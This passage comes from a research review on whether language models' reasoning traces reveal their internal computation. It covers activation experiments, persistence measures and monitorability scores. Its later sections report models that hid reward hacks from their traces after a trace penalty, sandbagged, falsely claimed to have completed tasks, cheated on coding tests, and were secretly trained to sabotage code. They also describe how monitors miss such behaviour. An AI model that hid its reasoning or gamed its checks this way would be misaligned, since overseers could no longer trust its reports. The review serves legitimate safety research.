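But some of these traces were summaries, which could easily have left out a long tally. Dai and Fan warn about this, saying that their categories describe what the trace displays. So a calculation missing from a displayed trace doesn't prove that the model did it silently.

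### Testing whether a model carries the total forward

Xue and colleagues suggest training probes to read the count after every letter, but, as with the probes on filler tokens, finding the count wouldn't show that the model uses it. For example, Dai and Fan trained a probe that could read the count almost perfectly from the activations at the last token of the prompt in six open models, yet changing the count along the direction the probe had found almost never changed the answer.

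A better test changes the stored total without changing the text, then adds more items. Dai and Fan took one sequence with C_B items and another with C_D. They copied the activations from the last 8 to 12 items of the second sequence into the same part of the first, in all but the lowest layers, and restored the original activations at the earlier items. They then added r new items and asked for the total. If the model continues from the stored count, it should answer C_D + r. If it re-reads the whole text, it should answer C_B + r. With 20 items in the first sequence, 30 in the second and 5 new ones, those answers would be 35 and 25.

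On new sequences, GPT-OSS-20B gave exactly C_D + r in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and GPT-OSS-120B in 7 of 18. Writing the first sequence's own activations back in changed nothing. In GPT-OSS-20B, copying only one, two or four items also had no effect, so the model seems to rely on counts spread over several recent items.

This is the best evidence that some models carry a running total forward, because re-reading the unchanged text would have given a different answer. It covers only three models, though. In a related test, Dai and Fan shifted the count at every item and found that the same three models' answers moved in the direction of the shift, by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit. The answers of three other models hardly changed.

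Models seem to work differently when the answer is already somewhere in the text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B stories in which objects go into, out of and between seven boxes. At the last token before the answer, a probe identified whether an object was in the box the question asked about with almost 90% accuracy (guessing gives about 50%). A probe for the location of every object mentioned in the story stayed below 30% (guessing gives about 12%). The model apparently gathered the information it needed about one box once the question had specified which box.

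An experiment that copied activations between prompts supports the same conclusion. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave four Gemma and Llama models prompts in which box R holds a rabbit, box S holds a sock and the two boxes then swap contents. If a model updated its record at the swap, it should get "sock" from the new record for box R when asked what that box holds. The models instead redirected the question from box R to box S and retrieved "sock" from where the text first mentioned it.

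Tang and colleagues suggest that naming the objects may remove the need for step-by-step updates. A model can't look up a count of identical items in the same way, because the count appears nowhere in the text. The division between named objects and counts isn't strict, however. When Dai and Fan used their copying test on object swaps in Gemma 4 26B, the model gave the location from the other story in 28% to 59% of cases, compared with 13% to 39% when they copied nothing new.

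With reasoning turned on, the model worked through the written swaps again and gave the correct location in 38 of the 39 cases where the copied activations had changed its immediate answer.

A trace can also contain its own running total. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through a long passage. When Qwen3-8B answered immediately, it attended to many records at once at the end. When it reasoned, it listed the records one by one, and its activations at each listed record revealed that record's position in the count with 98% accuracy. Without reasoning, its activations at the records in the original passage revealed their positions with only 46% accuracy.

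That comparison used traces in which the model had numbered its list, so the classifier may have partly picked up the written numbers. But Shan and colleagues also intervened on the activations and found signs that models keep and update an internal counter even when the list has no numbers. The trace then leaves out the running total, but a reader can still recover it by counting the listed records.

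## Measuring persistence in the activations

Researchers can record the activations over a whole trace and measure how they change, without specifying what they represent. This approach is more general than copying a count from one text into another, which requires knowing which quantity to look for. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* to compare reasoning models with the base models they came from. They looked for modes, patterns of internal activity that last for several sentences.

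### From a trace to a sequence of modes

Harrasse and colleagues split each trace into sentences and saved one activation vector per sentence, taken from a single layer at the sentence's last token. That token can attend to the whole sentence, so its activations can summarise the sentence's role in the trace.

These vectors contain thousands of numbers, so the researchers trained a small network to compress them, adapting a method from neuroscience called CEBRA. The network learns to place neighbouring sentences of a trace close together and to separate sentences from distant parts of the trace or from different problems.

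They then fitted a switching dynamical system to the compressed vectors. An ordinary dynamical system has one rule that predicts the next position from the current one. A switching system has several rules, and its current mode determines which one applies. Location data from a traveller's phone work in a similar way. Even without labels, the data usually reveal when the traveller was walking and when they were on a train, because the position changes differently. If zₜ is the compressed vector for sentence t and sₜ is its mode, then

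zₜ₊₁ = A(sₜ)zₜ + b(sₜ) + noise

P(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ.

An algorithm finds the modes, which aren't defined in advance, by alternating between estimating each sentence's mode from the current rules and improving the rules from those estimates. The researchers choose the number of modes using a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The result is a string of labels, such as AAAABBBBCC for a trace of ten sentences.

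### Four measures of the sequence

Regime persistence is the share of steps on which the mode stays the same:

persistence = (number of steps with sₜ₊₁ = sₜ) ÷ (number of sentences − 1).

The sequence AAAABBBBCC has nine steps, and the mode stays the same on seven of them, so its persistence is 7/9, or 0.78. Some repetition would happen by chance. If each label were drawn independently with the same frequencies (40% A, 40% B and 20% C), two neighbours would match with probability 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36.

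The effective number of states measures how many modes the model really uses. If πₖ is the share of sentences in mode k, it is

exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ).

Three equally common modes would give 3. The example gives 2.87, because C is rarer than the others.

Transition structure measures how far switching between modes is from uniformly random. For each mode, the researchers compute the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the probabilities of the next mode and equal probabilities. They then average the distances across modes. In the example, A is followed by A three times and by B once, so its probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Their distance from equal probabilities of ⅓ is 0.42. The distance is also 0.42 for B and 0.67 for C, so the average is 0.50.

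The spectral gap measures how quickly the current mode stops influencing the rest of the sequence. It is 1 − |λ₂|, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix T. A gap of 1 means the influence is gone after one step, and a gap near 0 means it lasts a long time. In the example, λ₂ is 0.75 and the gap is 0.25.

### Does reasoning training increase persistence?

Harrasse and colleagues tested four pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro. Each cell shows the base model's average followed by the reasoning model's.

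| Pair | Persistence | Effective number of states | Transition structure | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.70 → 0.82 | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.78 → 0.77 | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

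The paper's title says that reasoning training induces persistent states, but persistence rises clearly only for Llama-8B. The rise at 32B is smaller than the variation between runs and problem sets. Persistence barely changes for the two smaller Qwen pairs, and it fell in four of their eight comparisons on individual problem sets. It also fell when the researchers trained Llama-8B themselves on 100,000 of R1's traces, although they suggest that longer training might have raised it. The text is more cautious and describes transition structure, which rises in all four pairs, as the most consistent result.

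However, transition structure is largely a combination of the first two measures. If a mode stays the same with probability p, and no other mode follows it more often than 1/K of the time, its distance from equal probabilities among K modes is exactly p − 1/K. Persistence minus 1/(effective number of states) matches all eight values in the table to within 0.02. For Qwen-1.5B, this gives 0.40 before training and 0.60 after, against the reported 0.39 and 0.61. Nearly all of that increase comes from the additional modes.

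This also suggests a reading of the table that supports the paper's title. With K equally common modes, two neighbouring labels match by chance with probability 1/K, so p − 1/K is the persistence above chance. A model with five modes that stays in the same mode 79% of the time is more persistent, relative to chance, than a model with fewer than three modes that stays 78% of the time. Persistence above chance rises in all four pairs.

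Measuring persistence depends on fitting the right number of modes. Harrasse and colleagues prove that the data no longer determine persistence if the system has more modes than it needs. A surplus mode can be an exact copy of another, and the system fits equally well whether or not the labels alternate between the two. If X is a copy of A, the sequence AAAA might become AXXA, which lowers the measured persistence even though the language model has not changed.

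In another comparison, the researchers fixed the number of modes at five and kept only the GSM8K problems (school mathematics) that both models in a pair had solved. After reasoning training, the average probability of staying in a mode rose from 0.71 to 0.90 for Qwen-14B and from 0.56 to 0.69 for Qwen-1.5B. Qwen-14B's modes lasted 8.7 sentences on average, up from 2.9. Because both models had solved every problem, differences in accuracy can't explain the increase, and this result supports the claim in the paper's title much better than the main table does. But when the criterion chose the number of modes, the base models effectively used fewer than four on GSM8K. Five may have been too many for them, which would have lowered their persistence and exaggerated the difference. For the two smaller Qwen pairs, the effect of training on persistence ranges from almost nothing to a large increase,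 depending on how the researchers set the number of modes.

### Three controls and an intervention

The compression network could itself create persistence, because it learns to place neighbouring sentences close together. Harrasse and colleagues therefore retrained it on random pairs of non-neighbouring sentences from the same trace. With five modes, the reasoning models still had higher persistence than their counterparts in all 12 combinations of three model pairs and four problem sets.

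They also shuffled the sentences before fitting the system. For the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, the system then stayed in one mode for an average of 2.1 sentences, down from 6.1, and predicted the next vector worse than a single linear rule did. The modes therefore depend on sentence order, but they would also do so if they only followed the topic of the text.

In the state-swap test, the researchers kept the fitted rules but randomly changed which rule went with which mode, and predictions became much worse. The researchers count this among their causal interventions, but the swap changes only their statistical system, not the language model. The algorithm also uses the whole trace, including the next sentence, to estimate each mode, so its labels have a built-in advantage over random ones.

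A separate experiment did intervene on the language models. Every 20 tokens, the researchers nudged a base model's activations towards the mode that its reasoning counterpart would most likely enter next. They used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of 50 such GSM8K problems in at least one of eight new attempts. In the other five tests, the rate was 22% to 46%. The baseline is zero because the researchers chose problems that the base model had failed, and it would probably have solved some of them in eight new attempts without nudges. A comparison with random nudges would also help show how much of the improvement came from the modes.

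### Hidden modes and visible stages

A mode may only reflect what kind of sentence the model is writing. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence by its role in the solution. In Qwen-1.5B, one mode contained 78% of the text expressing uncertainty and 68% of the text checking earlier work. They interpret this as specialisation, but it also means a reader could often guess the mode from the text.

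The choice of layer makes this more likely. The main table uses the last layer for the three smaller pairs, and the paper explains that activations there mostly reflect the next token. When the average also includes a middle layer, persistence still rises for Llama-8B but hardly at all for the two Qwen pairs.

The stages visible in a trace's text also persist. *PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) divided the traces of four small reasoning models into steps and used a language model to sort each step by its text into one of four categories.

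| Category | Share of steps in the long run | Chance that the next step is in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and computation | 50.1% | 71.5% |
| Uncertainty and verification | 23.8% | 43.8% |
| Setup and retrieval | 13.3% | 41.9% |
| Final answer | 12.8% | 46.6% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the shares, gives a persistence of 0.58, compared with 0.34 by chance. This calculation uses no activations. The steps here are blocks of text separated by blank lines. Labels for single sentences would probably persist longer, because neighbouring sentences in a block often serve the same purpose. Much of the 0.7 to 0.8 that Harrasse and colleagues measured could therefore come from how written solutions are ordinarily organised.

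PRISM also fits hidden regimes to the activations across a model's layers, and the regimes contain some information that the four categories miss. In one 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, setup steps that ended in one regime were followed by another setup step 80% of the time, compared with 35% for setup steps that ended in a different regime. The difference might come from something that isn't in the text, or from details of the wording that four broad categories can't capture.

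### The effect of trace length

Reasoning models usually write longer traces than their base models, and length alone can raise persistence. Suppose a solution has three stages of two sentences each. The stage stays the same on three of the five steps from one sentence to the next, so persistence is 0.60. If the model spends ten sentences on each stage, the stage stays the same on 27 of 29 steps and persistence rises to 0.93, although the number of stages and the chance level haven't changed. Harrasse and colleagues' controls don't match the traces for length.

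The same problem affects measures of the path that activations take. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied a measure called directness:

directness = (distance from the first activation to the last) ÷ (total distance travelled).

A straight path has a directness of 1. In a random walk with equal steps, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so directness is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. A longer trace can therefore look less direct even if the activations move in the same way throughout.

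The researchers compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training, using 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and a type of logic puzzle. In programming, the reasoning models' paths seemed much less direct on harder problems, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. The researchers then used a regression to remove the part of directness predicted by the logarithm of the trace's length. The correlation changed to +0.41, so paths on harder problems tended to be more direct for their length.

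After this correction, the correlation for the other models in programming was −0.04, which suggests a real difference associated with reasoning training. The difference was smaller in mathematics (+0.05 compared with −0.11) and nearly absent in the logic puzzles (+0.26 compared with +0.24). The size of the effect in programming also varied with the correction method. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that any comparison of paths during generation must first correct for length. The same applies to persistence, especially when one model writes far more than the other.

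### Measuring movement from token to token

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, propose a score that needs no fitted modes. Their StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition) measures how much the activations change from one token to the next, with most weight on the layers that are doing the most at that token. If h(l, t) is the activation vector at layer l and token t, they compute two distances:

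change over time: D(l, t) = ‖h(l, t) − h(l, t−1)‖

change between layers: E(l, t) = ‖h(l, t) − h(l−1, t)‖.

The weight of layer l at token t is

W(l, t) = exp(E(l, t)) / Σₖ exp(E(k, t)),

and StALT is the average over all tokens of Σₗ W(l, t) D(l, t).

Suppose a model has three layers, and at some token the changes between layers are 1, 1 and 3. The weights are then about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. If the changes over time are 2, 4 and 6, the token scores about 5.4, compared with 4 for a simple average. A high score means the activations are changing a lot, so StALT does not measure persistence.

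Furuya and Tanimura tested whether the score is higher for traces that end in a correct answer. The table gives the probability that the score ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.50. For comparison, the table also includes a much simpler method that ranks shorter traces higher.

| Model | MATH-500, StALT | MATH-500, length | GPQA Diamond, StALT | GPQA Diamond, length |
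|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Counting tokens predicts which traces are correct about as well as StALT in most cases, and much better for GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA Diamond. StALT does provide some information beyond length. When the researchers compared only traces of similar length from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, StALT still predicted which ones were correct.

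Furuya and Tanimura also changed how much reasoning Qwen3-4B had to do. StALT rose when they turned on the model's thinking mode. It fell when the prompt supplied more of a worked solution, for both correct and incorrect answers. It also fell when they trained the model on solutions to the same problems, even though accuracy improved slightly. They conclude that StALT reflects internal reasoning. But all of these changes also affect what the model writes, and activations differ between neighbouring tokens partly because the words differ, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the text from the effect of unwritten computation.

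### Persistent behaviour and its geometry

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, compare the activations with behaviour in a conversation. Their framework, History-Echoes, covers three behaviours: wrong answers to factual questions, refusals, and agreement with an answer the user suggests. For each behaviour, they add two probabilities:

carryover = P(present | present in the previous answer) + P(absent | absent in the previous answer).

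One measure of persistence adds the rate at which models refuse after a refusal to the rate at which they comply after complying. The sum is 1 if the previous answer has no influence. On one set of questions, the rates were 90% and 67%, which gives 1.57. The average over three open models and six datasets was 1.31.

Simhi and colleagues averaged the activations at the first token of answers that showed each behaviour, averaged those of answers that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34° to 67° for refusals and 6° to 28° for the other two behaviours. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with more carryover (a rank correlation of 0.78). They describe this as a "geometric trap" that makes it hard for a model to leave its current behaviour.

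Other results in the paper make the trap less convincing. The researchers had ordered the questions so that each resembled the one before, so even a model with no memory would refuse several harmful questions in a row. When they shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same but carryover barely increased with the angle, so a large angle is not enough to keep a model in one behaviour.

They also kept the final question fixed and varied what came before it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two probabilities then summed to between 1.03 and 1.20. For the two sets of refusal questions, the sums were 1.17 and 1.05, compared with 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because the main figures average three models and the later test used only questions on which the behaviour varied. Still, it suggests that similar questions produced much of the apparent carryover and that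 the conversation itself had a smaller effect.

The behavioural part of the method works on closed models, since it needs only their answers. GPT-5 scored between 1.02 and 1.23 on four datasets, and Claude Opus 4.5 between 0.99 and 1.40. A model can show this kind of persistence without a hidden state, because the earlier answers are in its input and it can continue the pattern.

### Why a persistent mode is not a persistent belief

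A mode describes how activations change, not what they represent. A model that adds up a long list may stay in a calculation mode for the whole trace, and so have high regime persistence, while its total changes with every sentence. Another model may have lower regime persistence because it moves from setup to calculation to checking, yet keep option B as its answer from the start. Probes suggest that R1 often settles on an answer early on easy exam questions. A model holding a secret number through a guessing game would have to keep one particular value, and staying in one mode doesn't guarantee this because many values are compatible with the same mode.

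None of these scores measures unfaithfulness on its own either, because they don't compare the content of the trace with the computation behind it. Suppose two traces produce the modes AAAABBBBCC. One accurately describes a calculation, while the other argues for a professor's answer without mentioning the professor. Both have a persistence of 0.78. StALT has the same limitation, because a trace can reach the correct answer and still leave out what determined it.

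A score could still be a useful warning sign if it differed reliably between traces that researchers already know to be faithful or unfaithful. VERITAS passed a test like this, but its classifier uses specific internal words, which a reader can compare with the trace, unlike a mode labelled A.

### Holding a thought while copying a sentence

A more direct way to look for unstated content is to have the model think about one thing while it writes about another. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic prompted a series of Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured how closely the activations at each token of the sentence aligned with a vector that represents aquariums.

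In some layers, the activations represented aquariums while the model wrote the unrelated sentence. With an instruction not to think about aquariums, the representation was weaker but still above its normal level. Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to directly instructing it to do so. The basic result appeared in every model Lindsey tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1.

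The written sentence doesn't hint at the aquariums, so this is much better evidence than a high persistence score that the activations can hold content unrelated to the text. Mentioning a word might be enough to activate its representation, which could explain why the signal stayed above normal when the model was told to avoid it. But the signal differed between the two instructions, which shows that the model can also adjust it on request.

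The aquariums task doesn't show that the model can maintain an idea it generated itself, because "aquariums" is in the prompt and the model can attend to it at every token. The task also doesn't test whether the model can reason with the idea, since there is nothing to work out about aquariums.

Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes a later test in which Claude copied an unrelated sentence after being told to think about the Golden Gate Bridge. Both "bridge" and "California" appeared in its J-space, Anthropic's name for a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that can be active without the model writing that word. California is not part of the bridge's name, so the model had activated a related idea as well as the one in its instructions.

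Axios also describes a model that researchers had secretly trained to sabotage code. The words "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space at the start of ordinary coding responses. A monitor could compare such words with the visible text and investigate any mismatch. These words were easy to interpret because the researchers already knew about the sabotage. In an unfamiliar model, "fraud" might also appear because the code is meant to detect fraud.

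## How training and scale change what the trace reveals

A developer can change what a trace reveals without meaning to. Training makes some kinds of trace more common than others, and a more capable model can do more of a task without writing anything down. Findings about one model's traces may therefore not hold for its successor.

### What a reward for the answer leaves open

When a model attempts the same problem many times in training and the reward depends only on the final answer, training makes whatever preceded the correct answers more likely, including the text of the trace. If the model can't solve the problem without writing, training favours traces with useful steps because they lead to more correct answers. But when the model can solve it without writing, those traces earn no more reward than traces that contribute nothing to the answer. Anthropic's artificial quizzes, which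 rewarded Claude for following a hint, were an extreme case of this.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of transfer. The model learns to write text that helps it produce a rewarded output, and a monitor uses that text for a different purpose, such as predicting whether the output is harmful. A coding agent may need to write down which function it will edit, but it can usually do the task without writing that the edit does nothing except make the tests pass.

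Rewarding only outputs can make traces either more revealing or less. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers can improve monitorability, and linked the improvement to the model's responses becoming less varied. Training on extremely hard problems brought almost no improvement.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that rewarding safe-looking outputs can also make traces look safe, even if the grader never reads them. The model may generalise from writing safe-looking outputs to writing safe-looking traces. A safe-looking trace also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces such traces.

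### Google's accidental penalty

A penalty on the trace puts much more direct pressure on what the model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). These figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

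| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the trace | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the trace did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of hacking rise in step with the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the trace rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

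In a comparable run without the trace visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, rather than further training in general. Google analysed an existing run rather than a designed experiment, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

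OpenAI has also accidentally graded traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on traces would make them less informative.

### A score for monitorability

To detect such changes, a developer needs a measure that it can compare across models. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed one that OpenAI now uses. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the trace and predicts whether the model's behaviour has some property, such as tampering with tests. The score is

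monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor's true positive rate is how often it flags cases that have the property, and its true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it.

Suppose an agent tampers with tests in 100 of 500 tasks. The monitor flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 40 of the other 400. It therefore catches 0.8 of the tampering and correctly clears 0.9 of the remaining tasks, and the score is the product, 0.72. A monitor that flips a coin would score 0.25, and one that flags everything would score 0.

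The score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves. If a later model tampered in 100 of 10,100 tasks and the monitor's two rates stayed the same, the score would still be 0.72. F1, a common measure that is lower when there are more false alarms per correct flag, would fall from 0.73 to 0.14 only because tampering was rarer. But the monitor would be much less useful, since it would raise 1,000 false alarms to catch 80 real cases. The score is therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether a monitor is good enough to use.

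How much a trace reveals depends on the monitor as well as the model. Guan and colleagues note that a monitor that can't read French would be unable to monitor a trace in French, even if the trace were accurate.

They apply the score to three kinds of test. Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can identify without the trace. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have cheated. Process tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solution methods, and the monitor looks for one of those methods in the traces of correct answers. Intervention tests change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer.

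In intervention tests, researchers usually can't tell which individual answers a hint caused. Suppose a model picks an option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must have caused at least 71% (0.60/0.85) of the answers that match it, so Guan and colleagues would give a monitor full credit for true positives once it flags 71% of those answers.

This scoring can overstate how well a monitor performs. In their example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, so the hint caused 94% of the answers that match it. A monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get a perfect true positive rate.

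### Longer traces, more training and larger models

Guan and colleagues tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-5 Thinking and o3, and a few models from other developers. When they had a model reason more, its traces got longer and its monitorability generally rose. Monitors given only the trace did much better than those given only the model's actions and answers.

Anthropic had found that traces which left out a hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because OpenAI varied how much effort a model put into its tasks, while Anthropic compared traces that happened to be long or short, which could also differ in the question or the type of hint.

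The monitors missed very little in most of the misbehaviour tests. The exception was a set of tasks that the models couldn't complete because they lacked a tool or essential information. Some models claimed to have done the work, and their traces gave no sign that this was false. Guan and colleagues point out that a model probably needs no written reasoning to tell such a simple lie.

A small model that reasons for longer can often match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its traces are more monitorable. Running the small model this way takes more computation, which Guan and colleagues call a "monitorability tax".

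They also found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in OpenAI's largest training runs. Late in one run, a test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives wrong answers to hide an ability, seemed to contradict this.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later traced the drop to chance. They had kept every problem on which the model seemed to sandbag more often when it had a reason to. With only 30 answers per condition, some problems met this criterion by luck, so the monitor lost points for failing to detect sandbagging that had not occurred.

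The corrected method uses some of the answers to choose the problems and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600, too few problems qualified to give a score. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that the traces would have revealed sandbagging at that stage, because there was hardly any sandbagging left to detect.

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues wrote that the trends they had seen gave no particular reason to worry. Astra has since scored lower than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

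### How much control a model has over its trace

A monitor could also miss misbehaviour if the model can control what its trace contains. CoT controllability is a model's ability to control properties of its trace in ways that make the trace harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of controllability that pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

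Across 13 models, scores for controlling the trace ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled its trace 2.7% of the time and its final output 61.9% of the time, according to *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, the researchers' summary on LessWrong. Some models noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

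Larger models had somewhat more control, but control decreased when models reasoned for longer and during reinforcement learning. For one open 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the score fell more than tenfold. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but acknowledged that it did not know why the scores were so low.

The ability to follow an instruction about lowercase letters is only a proxy for the ability that matters to a monitor, which is doing the task while leaving an incriminating thought out of the trace. A model might have either ability without the other.

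Later evidence makes the March result look less general. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its trace, stronger than any model available in October 2026. Google released it before the test existed, so if Cheng is right, at least one model already in use in March had far more control than OpenAI's range suggested. Astra also has more control over its trace than its predecessor, and OpenAI's researchers have since reconsidered the effect of reinforcement learning.

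### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how different stages of model development affect CoT controllability and the ability to solve problems without a trace. It found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. The March experiment had found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, at least for a small model trained only on mathematics. The effect therefore probably depends on what the training rewards, so developers can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low.

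The ability to work without a trace depends partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens in a text,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ).

OpenAI found that base models (those trained only to predict text) with lower perplexity can solve more problems without a reasoning trace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting text, so lower is better. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

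A plausible reason for this is that much of what people write skips the working. To predict the answer that follows an exercise in a textbook, a model has to do at least some of the calculation internally, and a model that does this better will have a lower perplexity.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two and calls on developers to publish it for their own models. draganover writes that improvements in perplexity "consistently lead to" better unwritten reasoning. A correlation across models doesn't establish this, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger. But the practical problem is the same whichever of these is the cause. Developers want all of them to improve, so no one is likely to hold back better text prediction to preserve monitorability.

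Some architectural changes have the same effect. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

That conclusion is a forecast from two proxies, which OpenAI itself calls imperfect. A model may still write out its reasoning when it could solve the problem without writing, and it may not control its trace even if it can. Direct measurements of monitorability have already fallen for Astra, which makes the forecast more convincing, but this is evidence from only one model.

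### Training traces to be informative

Anwar and colleagues tried to reverse such losses with further training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. The training uses no labels of good and bad behaviour. It also uses no monitor, because rewarding a model when a monitor reads its trace correctly would risk teaching the model to satisfy that particular monitor.

The quantity they want to increase is the mutual information between trace and output, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already has the prompt. To estimate it, they sample several traces and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for a trace z and its output o is

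r = (1/length of o) × [ln P(o | prompt, z) − ln(average of P(o | prompt, z′) over all sampled traces z′)].

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because the choice of trace would not affect the output's probability.

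Anwar and colleagues cap the reward for the most informative quarter of traces so that training concentrates on the less informative ones. They also penalise the model for changing the outputs it produces after a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could earn more reward by giving ordinary words private meanings, as in the add-ten code.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose traces had been deliberately made less informative. The first was GPT-OSS-120B after training that rewarded shorter traces. A language model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility, and the combined score on GPQA Diamond had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of problems, it recovered 42% and 24%. They write in their abstract that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability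 in the three models, but that claim is too strong for GPT-OSS-120B.

The second was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to pass visible coding tests without solving the problem and without a monitor detecting it. Tests hidden from the model showed whether a solution worked.

| | Before | Reward without the constraint | Reward with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
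| Correct solutions | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Share of cheating that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other solutions | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

Anwar and colleagues prefer the constrained version because it solves more problems and causes fewer false alarms. But the unconstrained version would rank higher on OpenAI's score, at about 0.44 compared with 0.36, both far above the original 0.01. Even with the constraint, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

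Most of the improvement came from changed behaviour. The share of all solutions that cheated without being flagged by the monitor fell from about 85% before the new training to about 17% afterwards. The drop in cheating alone would have reduced that share to 26%, even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of the cheating. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", where the model behaves the same way but its trace now shows it, from "replacement", where both the trace and the behaviour change. They found that replacement produced most of the gain in correct solutions.

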